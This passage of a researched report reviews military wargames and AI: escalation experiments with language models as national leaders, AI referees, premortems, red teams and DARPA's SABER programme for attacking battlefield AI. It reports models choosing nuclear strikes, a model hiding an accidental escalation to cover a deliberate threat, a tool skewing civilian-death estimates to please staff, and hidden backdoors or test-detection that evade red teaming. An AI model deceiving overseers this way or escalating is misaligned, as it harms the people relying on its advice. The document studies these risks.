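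Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the wargame as closer to a seminar than a simulation. Each of 14 executives suggested how to respond, and officers and officials asked questions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. The biggest was the need for a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much freedom to give AI agents as the threat grows. In wartime, the agents might act without waiting for a person.

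The exercise was likely to produce a call for more automation, because the organisers began with an attack too fast for people to handle and then asked companies that sell automated defences how to respond. That may well be the right policy for defending a network. But since nobody simulated the fight, the exercise could not show what happens when an autonomous defender shuts down the wrong system in a crisis, or when the other side mistakes its response for an attack. A second game could test both cases and would cost little compared with the tools the Army plans to buy.

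The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tested whether an AI playing Russia made a believable opponent. In a June 2026 game set in the Arctic, defence attachés from NATO countries played against it. The organisers had no Russian officers to compare it with, so they relied on the opinions of the attachés and outside experts on Russia.

### Why games do not yield probabilities

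If a crisis game is run four times and nobody uses nuclear weapons, the chance of nuclear use in each run could still be as high as 53%, because four peaceful runs would then occur about one time in twenty. By the same standard, even 43 peaceful runs would not rule out a chance of about 7%. These figures apply only once the crisis in the scenario has begun. Converting them to an annual risk also requires an estimate of how often such crises happen, which the game cannot provide because its designer started the crisis.

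The players are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. They know that nobody will die and that they will go home afterward. An American playing a Chinese general brings American ideas about China to the role. League and Dawson add that games push players to act, whereas real governments often wait. Designers have little choice about this, since a game in which everyone sensibly waits for more information would be dull. A high rate of escalation in a game may therefore reflect the format more than the leaders it is supposed to represent.

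An adjudicator's ruling can also create a finding. If the adjudicator rules that a jammed drone fires on a ship, the players may go to war over it, and the report may then describe how jamming led to war. Readers have to separate what the players chose from what the organisers told them had happened.

### The case for control, and the reply

League and Dawson propose treating games as experiments. Most of the games they have reviewed that were described as analytic had too few runs, poor controls and no proper account of error. Rautenbach (2025) makes a similar case in *Play to prevent*, recommending that researchers simplify games until they can vary one factor, such as whether players have an AI adviser, and run them dozens or hundreds of times.

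In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial in which different groups faced a rival with different levels of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic coercion, whatever the rival's AI could do. This result weighs against the RAND game's but does not flatly contradict it, because CSIS varied what players believed about a rival's technology, while the RAND players had to deal with machines in action.

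A finding of "no effect" is also credible only with a large sample. Suppose AI advice raised the share of games that end in serious escalation from 30% to 50%, an alarming change. Researchers would need about 90 games with the advice and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At ten players per game, that is 1,800 people, few of whom could be generals. League and Dawson accept that human games on this scale are unaffordable, which is one reason they want to use language models as players.

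Controlling what happens in a game also limits what it can test. In an earlier version of the Hoover game, players advised an American president on whether to let a new weapon fire automatically. The designers varied what groups heard about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Whatever the players advised, the president chose fully automatic fire and the weapon misfired, so that every group faced the same second crisis. This makes the groups comparable, but the game cannot show whether caution would have worked, because the players' first decision could not prevent the accident.

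Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that how players reach a decision matters as well as what they decide, particularly when a game runs only once or twice. Players bring professional habits and unspoken beliefs that an interview might never uncover. Limiting players in the RAND game to five permitted moves would have ruled out the one-ship blockade, and with it the game's most interesting misunderstanding. Defenders of the US Naval War College's methods, also writing in War on the Rocks, dispute the related idea that adding technology to a game makes it more rigorous.

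The dispute goes back to the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians wanted to model deterrence with game theory and economics, while its social scientists preferred political games that drew on intuition and judgement. The mathematicians' approach came to dominate Cold War thinking. For military AI, it probably makes sense to start with open games, which can suggest a mechanism such as the misread blockade, and then test that mechanism in many runs of a simpler game. Researchers have done a fair amount of open gaming but very little of this testing.

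### Whether games change policy

Proud Prophet, a secret US game of 1983, is the usual example of an influential wargame. It ended in a nuclear exchange that left the world in ruins. Rautenbach writes that it shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that a nuclear war could be controlled. A stronger causal claim would be hard to support, because much of the public story comes from people who took part, and other events of the early 1980s also gave American leaders reason to fear a nuclear war.

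Within days of the Army exercises, officials had told reporters which policy they were reconsidering, and the Army planned to pilot new tools within 30 to 90 days. The best-documented effect of any game described here is therefore a move towards giving AI more autonomy, and it came from an exercise that was not about catastrophe. The Army had set money aside, and a commander who could act on the results was present. The RAND exercises involved former officials and led to a published report. Some of the players may have changed their minds or their agencies' plans, but there is no public record of a decision that followed.

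Outsiders see only a small part of military wargaming because many games are classified, including some of those most likely to have involved real war plans and serving commanders. Even inside the government, results are hard to obtain. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts the cost of a typical analytical game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and cites a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that there were barriers to obtaining wargame data. One service could pay for a game without knowing that another had already run it. Public reporting on unclassified games is also incomplete. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page counts hundreds of "Day After" simulations, while the reports on the robot and virus scenarios cover fourteen.

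## Simulated crises in which language models make the decisions

Researchers can run a crisis game hundreds of times in a few hours when language models are the players. Several teams have tried this since 2024, mostly to find out how the models behave, because armed forces already use such models to draft plans and analysis. Some researchers also have the much more ambitious hope of learning how human leaders would act.

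### How the experiments work

The researcher describes a state, including its history, forces and aims, and instructs a model to act as its leader. Each turn, a program sends each player an account of what has happened, collects the moves, works out the results and passes a summary on to the next turn.

In most experiments the players choose from a menu of actions that runs from peace talks to nuclear attack. In others they write any move they like, and a referee, often another language model, decides the result. Menus are easier to score because the researcher can assign points to each action in advance. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave peace negotiations −2 points and nuclear escalation 60. On that scale, thirty rounds of negotiation cancel out one nuclear escalation, so an average score depends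 heavily on the researchers' choice of weights.

A model's answer to the same question may vary because the process that generates it is partly random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Because answers vary, researchers repeat each game, often about ten times.

### Early experiments

The suspicion that automation makes wargames more violent is older than language models. A brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study that found wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

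Rivera's team simulated 14 days of interaction between eight fictional states, which could choose from 27 actions. One model at a time played all eight states, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The team tested five models and ran each simulation ten times. Most models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases a state used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no pattern the team could predict. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. An armed force is unlikely to deploy such a model, so its behaviour matters mainly as a clue to what this training does.

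Those games had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models using the earlier version of the Hoover Institution's game about an automatic weapon in a crisis with China. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played it, and models played it separately. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The models were also bad at imitating different kinds of people, since telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it did not show how experts and models would compare when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

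A cautious AI can also invite pressure from an adversary. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in which Americans playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by AI and one led by people. The players grew more willing to push the AI-led council, seemingly because they thought it wanted to avoid confrontation. The human-led council refused to fight for the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent ships under escort through China's blockade and told China that attacking an American satellite was an act of war. The players' own ideas about China may explain part of the difference.

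In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They reran Rivera's neutral scenario ten times for each change they tried, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
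| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Tell the model to balance objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Tell the model to consider de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Without changes, the eight states took about six nuclear actions in total over ten games. With the de-escalation instruction they took none. The states still became more aggressive as the game went on, reaching an average of 6.5 on the last day.

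Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support only the narrower claim that users can strongly influence one small model. If adding fewer than 50 words can make the model's choices less aggressive, adding a different 50 could presumably make them more aggressive, and an officer in a crisis may not think to add the words that reduce aggression. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the states achieved their objectives, so a state that gave in at once would have scored well.

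*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the same design to measure harm to civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 each played 30 games of an air conflict among six unnamed states. LLaMA struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in 67% of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 17%. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths based on real attacks. Average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing the models with single questions would not have revealed this increase.

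Drinkall notes that half of the 30 options were strikes. Five of these were on civilian targets. Six players taking three actions a turn for 14 turns would make 252 choices per game. If they chose at random, about 42 would be strikes on civilian targets. LLaMA, the worst of the three models, averaged 3.5 such strikes. The models therefore mostly avoided these targets, but a tool that recommends bombing a hospital even occasionally is still dangerous if its users tend to accept its suggestions.

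### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February 2026, reported the experiment that attracted the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, playing 21 games across seven scenarios for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do, whether or not it was true. Both sides then moved at once, each choosing one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew that it was accidental.

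At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic strike. A model reached all-out strategic attack three times, once when Gemini chose it and twice when simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any of them made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 7% of choices. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

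GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. In one game against Gemini, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes just before time ran out. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, and a simulated accident turned the strikes into a full-scale attack.

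Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. The scenarios with deadlines also contained very strong hints. In one, players read that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that a state facing the destruction of its regime had to consider all options.

The rules also rewarded escalation, which gave a player trying to win good reason to use nuclear weapons. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned limited territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and their full value after that. A state could win by launching an all-out attack, since the game counted mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn. The game did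 not show players the scoring numbers, but it did show them territory changing hands.

The rules do not fully explain the results, though. In the scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

### The same question, asked in different ways

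The cause of any one decision is hard to find in a game with many turns. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

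In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

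Jensen and colleagues then checked how much the answers depended on the way they asked.

| Change | Result in the escalation scenarios |
|---|---|
| Ask again | All five answers matched for 43% of questions; for 24%, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| Change the state that the model advises | Nuclear answers averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States |
| Add sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike | Nuclear answers rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models, with no significant change for the other five |
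| Shuffle the options | Each position drew 17–23% of answers, where 20% would mean that order made no difference |
| Add "None of the above" | Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers |

The results therefore depended heavily on the identity of the state and little on the order of the options. The differences between states may be realistic, since some states threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy. But in an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they advised the United States or Britain. Because the tendency reversed between the two tests, it is a poor guide to how the next model will behave.

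Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to join arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. This was partly due to the answer options. When models could reject both "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on conditions.

The language used can also affect a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models a fixed history of nine escalating rounds and asked for one decision in the tenth, changing only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, so a refusal in a chat does not show what a model will do when launching is one option in a game.

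Nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games and in under 2% of the benchmark's answers look contradictory, but they measure different things. Payne counted games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

At 1% per choice, the rate per game would be 27%, so counting by game explains a good part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the models, the scenarios and the rewards for escalating.

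### What makes the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate mainly to the text they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the training text. Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation and say that nobody knows how models weigh such material.

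Payne puts more emphasis on later training. He suspects that human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation only up to a threshold, and that the prospect of certain defeat could push it past that threshold. Panda and Reddie reverse this hypothesis, describing it as a claim that training makes models more likely to escalate. The violence of GPT-4-Base in Rivera's experiment fits Payne's version, though it is only one model.

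League and Dawson suspect that the design of these games leads the models to escalate. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players that wrote their own moves and set their own goals. The crisis produced some nuclear demonstrations but no war. They then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still found ways out of the crisis. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to settle the question.

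None of these explanations accounts for all the results. Training text alone would be unlikely to make GPT-5.2 change so much between scenarios, and if only the goal mattered, GPT-5.2 and Claude should have behaved more alike in the alliance scenario. The two factors may also combine, since a goal could give a model a reason to coerce its opponent and the strategic literature in its training text could show it how.

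### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose using one scenario and one fixed version of one model, so that an update cannot change the player partway through. Researchers would vary whether the players set their own goals and whether they write their own moves, which gives four kinds of game. Existing experiments roughly cover three of them.

| | Players set their own goals | Players receive a goal |
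|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | League and Dawson's first two versions, without war | League and Dawson's third version, with nuclear use |
| Players choose from a menu | Not covered | Payne's games, mostly with nuclear use |

The likely cause would be the goal if nuclear use were common only in the right-hand column, and the menu if it were common only in the bottom row. High rates in all four cells would suggest that the model itself was the cause. With 75 games of each kind, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 30% to 46% between the columns or between the rows. The total of 300 games is well within the few hundred runs that League and Dawson suggest.

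The experiment would benefit from a third factor, whether players lose territory by showing restraint, because Payne's scoring rule alone could have produced much of the escalation. The experiment would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation directly. That would require training two copies of an open model, one of them with much more writing on concessions and ending wars, and having both play the same games.

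More runs do not correct a bias present in every run. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale. Researchers need to check the model against something outside it, such as human players, historical decisions or games that mathematicians have solved, but none of these covers a nuclear war.

### When a model is also the referee

Games in which players write their own moves need a referee, and people cannot referee hundreds of games in an afternoon. If a language model referees instead, models determine both what a state attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that the referee can then become a source of escalation. A single ruling can start a fight that no player chose, as it can with a human referee.

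Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much an AI referee's rulings vary, using 378 moves from nine games about an AI security incident. The players followed a script and the die rolls were fixed, so only the referee could change whether a move succeeded. Sometimes the referee could adjust a difficulty number from a rulebook, and sometimes it set the number freely. Rerunning the same model changed 3–6% of outcomes with the rulebook and 14–16% without it. Switching between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro added only about 3 percentage points, a difference too small for nine games to confirm.

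Each game had 42 moves on average, so on a second run a referee without a rulebook would change the outcomes of about six moves, and a referee with one would change about two. Epstein's scripted players did not react to rulings, but live players would, so one changed ruling on the second turn could change the rest of the crisis.

This variation may not show up in totals. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successful moves changed by only eight. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often that finding appeared changed in every repeat run. A researcher who reports that jamming led to war in 30% of games should therefore report how many rulings that figure depends on.

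A consistent referee can still be wrong, and Epstein did not test which rulings were right. Payne's territory formula, for example, never varied, but it always favoured the more aggressive side.

Refereeing also complicates the four-way experiment. Researchers can use a fixed table to decide the outcomes of menu moves, but they need a judge for moves that players write themselves. A difference between the two kinds of game might therefore come from the judge. Researchers could reduce this problem by rewriting the menu moves in ordinary prose, giving both kinds to the same judge with the same rulebook, and having people check a sample.

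### Models as advisers

The experiments are most relevant to whether to use a model as an adviser. A staff officer who asks once whether to threaten nuclear force gets one answer and cannot tell from it that the model might give the opposite answer next time. Asking five times and showing the commander all five answers would take very little effort. But five matching answers would not prove that the advice was good, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

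A buyer would need to test the complete system, with the instructions, documents and settings that staff will use. The test should include deadlines, losing positions and one-sided goals, since GPT-5.2 would have looked very safe in a test without deadlines. Buyers cannot rely on results for the models tested so far, because newer versions have replaced most of them.

None of the nuclear experiments looked at whether officials would follow the models' advice. A commander might ignore a wild recommendation but accept one that is slightly too aggressive, in which case the extreme results would matter less than the ordinary ones.

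### Models as stand-ins for leaders

Panda and Reddie think treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to study human judgement. League and Dawson reply that people and AI will increasingly make decisions together, so the behaviour of the AI is a proper subject for a wargame. They agree that games played only by models reveal much more about models than about people.

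The evidence so far gives little reason to use models in place of leaders. Lamparth's models could not convincingly play a pacifist. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, which suggests that the model was repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Designers can give a model more detailed instructions, as the National Security Institute did when it built escalation thresholds into its simulated Russia, but those thresholds depend partly on the designers' beliefs about how Russia would act.

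No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several dangerous crises, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% rate of nuclear use in the simulations. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that held back leaders such as Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also points out that people may have been lucky, and that the taboo against nuclear use might break under pressure it has not yet faced, possibilities the experiments cannot confirm or rule out.

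### Finding crisis paths that nobody listed

Exploring is a more promising use, because a model's suggestion can be useful even if the model imitates a president poorly. Games that let models propose their own moves could turn up more than games that have them choose from a menu. But a model that recites history may add little, and Matlin lists a lack of strategic imagination among the ways such games fail.

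Even Payne's menu games produced sequences worth trying on human players. In one, a state shows restraint for so long that its rival stops taking its threats seriously, then strikes as a deadline approaches. In another, a state escalates by accident, doesn't admit it, and uses its rival's confusion as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Claude reasoned this way in several games. A defence ministry could ask its own officials how soon they would admit an accident, and whether the other side would believe them.

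Panda and Reddie would rather have models help people play. A model could look for flaws in a scenario before a game, draft the events that put players under pressure, suggest how an opponent might respond, and sort hundreds of pages of debriefing notes afterwards. In each case, a person can reject a bad suggestion before it affects the result.

### Why a rate of nuclear use is not a forecast

Like games with human players, these experiments do not estimate how often crises happen. They also put a model in charge, which no nuclear power proposes to do.

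The rate of nuclear use also depends on which games the designer chooses to run. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of its 14 games, but the rate was that high only because eight of the games had deadlines. If it behaved the same way in twelve open-ended games and two with deadlines, the rate would be about 29%. Nobody knows which mix is closer to the crises real governments will face.

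## Red teaming of plans and testing of AI systems

Red teaming is deliberate challenge by people acting as opponents or critics. An armed force that wants to rely on an AI tool can red-team both the tool and the plan that depends on it. A red team for plans looks for weak reasoning and needs little more than a meeting room, while a red team for systems tries to make the technology fail. An armed force needs both, because either the plan or the tool can be flawed even when the other is sound.

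### Four ways to challenge a plan

The simplest method is the key assumptions check. Planners list every claim that must be true for the plan to work, including those so familiar that nobody wrote them down. For each one, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and what would then happen to the plan. They need a backup plan for any assumption that is both doubtful and essential.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which a leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each member writes down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out, and the leader uses the reasons to revise the plan. In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project in which a previously silent team member revealed that the algorithms would run badly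 on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

A devil's advocate argues the best possible case against the group's preferred view, regardless of their own opinion. Two competing analysis teams study the same problem from opposing assumptions and then compare their conclusions. This costs more than appointing a devil's advocate, but no one has to argue alone against the rest of the group.

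### What the experiments found

Advocates of the premortem often say that it makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. Collins traces the figure to a 1989 experiment in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were good.

Later studies are somewhat more encouraging. In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to evaluate a lockdown plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Premortem teams found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at spotting the serious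 risks that had been missed in the real project behind the exercise. When 52 army cadets carried out short field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the usual military review, they committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer to plan.

The torpedo study comes closest to the problem of unprecedented catastrophe, but it examined only one case, and a faulty fuse is much easier to imagine than an accidental nuclear war.

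*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the most useful null result. Its four studies involved 2,345 people doing tasks such as predicting basketball results or pursuing health goals. The premortem again lowered confidence, but it also led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and made them no more likely to act to improve their results. These people worked alone, whereas Klein's version ends with a leader changing the plan. If a ministry skipped that last step, its planners would probably just become less confident in an unchanged plan.

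The evidence favours real disagreement over an assigned devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members truly disagreed avoided a one-sided search for information better than groups that used a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that a sincere minority stimulated more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. An earlier experiment had suggested that the role could backfire by prompting people to think up more support for their original view.

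A devil's advocate can still help when some members of the group really disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option if their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. A commander could find the real dissenters by asking staff to write down their views privately before the meeting.

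None of these experiments tested whole rival teams, and the best-known historical case is discouraging. In 1976, the CIA let a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, reassess the Soviet threat using the agency's own files. Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it turned out to have. A team chosen for its opinions is certain to dissent, but it may be less accurate than the people it challenges.

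There is little evidence from working analysts. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a small pilot review of intelligence publications. The minority that used techniques like these considered a broader range of outcomes than the others. RAND did not establish that they were more accurate and suggested controlled experiments to find out. In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three said they never used the techniques.

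### The rise and decline of military red teams

The US military took up red teaming for plans after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when commanders saw how badly they had misjudged what would follow. The Army founded a school for it, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, dates the founding to 2004, while the U.S. Army (2014) dates it to 2006. According to the school's course list, its full course lasted 18 weeks and was mainly for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. They studied non-Western thought and methods of critical thinking, then spent a week on a practical exercise.

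Within a decade, many of the commands that run US operations around the world had red teams. The school closed in 2021, and the Army named no successor. Coffee or Die quoted a former Special Forces commander who called the decision "shortsighted" and compared it to the Army's turn away from counterinsurgency after Vietnam. Gerber writes that many commands kept groups that imitate the enemy but gave up the teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning.

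In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the main international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team challenged both assumptions. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. A former team member chose these two successes, and a fair assessment would also count the challenges that proved unfounded. The planners' response is more telling. They accepted that the alternatives were possible, but they had no order to plan for them and no duty to present them to the decision-makers.

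Gerber proposes four reforms:

- Train all planners to test assumptions, starting with a module of perhaps two hours.
- Give permanent red teams only to commands that plan continuously for major wars, and send outside reviewers to the others.
- Audit the core assumptions every time a plan comes up for revision.
- Use forecasts to signal when an assumption needs another look.

She would also require planners to present the red team's findings to the commander and to record why they rejected any of them. This would take few resources, and it addresses the failure she saw at Central Command more directly than extra training would.

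Suppose a plan assumes that the supplier of an AI tool will keep the current model running for another year, and the staff who write it put the chance that this is wrong at 5%. Under the forecasting proposal, they could ask a panel of forecasters to update that figure every month, and agree in advance to review the plan if it passes 15%. A threshold that is too low would cause false alarms. If the staff track 20 assumptions and random fluctuation pushes each estimate over its threshold in 5% of months, they will face an average of one needless review a month and may start to ignore the alarms.

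Such triggers suit events that forecasters have some record of predicting, such as a change of supplier or the weakening of an ally's army. They would be much less useful for the catastrophe itself, because nobody can tell whether a forecaster who moves from 0.1% to 0.3% has learned anything. A command would do better to track the ordinary assumptions its safeguards depend on.

### A premortem on a targeting tool

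Suppose a command plans to use AI to find an enemy's mobile missile launchers in a conventional war between two nuclear powers. The leader tells the planning team, "It is day five. The enemy has put its nuclear forces on their highest alert because it thinks we are trying to disarm it. What went wrong?" The table gives some answers the team might write. The example is invented, but several answers are based on types of failure that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe.

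| Reason for the failure | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers rewarded the tool for confirmed finds, so it put easy targets ahead of important ones. | Score it on the value of the targets it finds. |
| Some launchers could carry nuclear warheads, and the tool gave all launchers the same label. | Require a senior commander's approval for each strike on that type of launcher. |
| The enemy hid launchers in ways that its published doctrine did not mention. | Have analysts search a sample of areas that the tool marked as empty. |
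| The tool learned that staff preferred options with low estimates of civilian deaths, and its estimates drifted down. | Have a separate team estimate deaths for a sample of strikes. |
| After a year with the tool, analysts could no longer read the images without it. | Hold regular exercises with the tool switched off. |
| The enemy's warning software counted the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack. | Avoid strikes near nuclear bases and prepare a message to the enemy's leaders. |

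In the last case the tool worked correctly, so testing it would not have revealed the danger. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that many participants would stop at blaming the enemy or the supplier. The leader should therefore keep each reason on the list until someone names a change the command itself can make. For example, the command can choose where its own missiles land, even though it cannot rewrite the enemy's software.

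A premortem, like hazard analysis, produces no probabilities, so the team still has to judge which reasons deserve money and time.

### What testers look for in a system

Testers of an AI system first look for plain errors. They compare its output with known answers, ideally in conditions that differ from those in its training data, such as another season or an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

They also look for ways an adversary could manipulate the system through its training data, its sensors or the model itself.

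Behaviour that changes outside the test is the hardest to find. It can change because someone planted a dormant flaw or because the model detects that it is being tested. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red teaming. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for a mechanical part, which cannot detect testing.

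Testing should also cover the people who use the system. In a programme on AI for air combat, test pilots could override the system and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* uses this case to argue for testing people and AI together. It also warns that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

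### The SABER programme

The most ambitious public attempt to test military AI in realistic conditions is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme aims to build a model red team that can assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that might enter service within one to three years.

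Researchers have known for more than a decade that they can fool AI by controlling what it sees, but they have mostly shown this in laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that laboratory researchers control the data and can see inside the model, while an enemy usually can do neither. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the danger, but they may also understate it, because a real enemy could combine an attack on the AI with hacking, jamming and physical deception. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

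The plan has two series of exercises, each lasting nine months and containing four experiments. In the first series, the red team tries to slow down a vehicle that drives itself across rough country. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, scores the red team's effectiveness as

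*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

For the vehicle, *P* is speed under attack divided by normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, adjusted to a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. The aim is for *R* to rise 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

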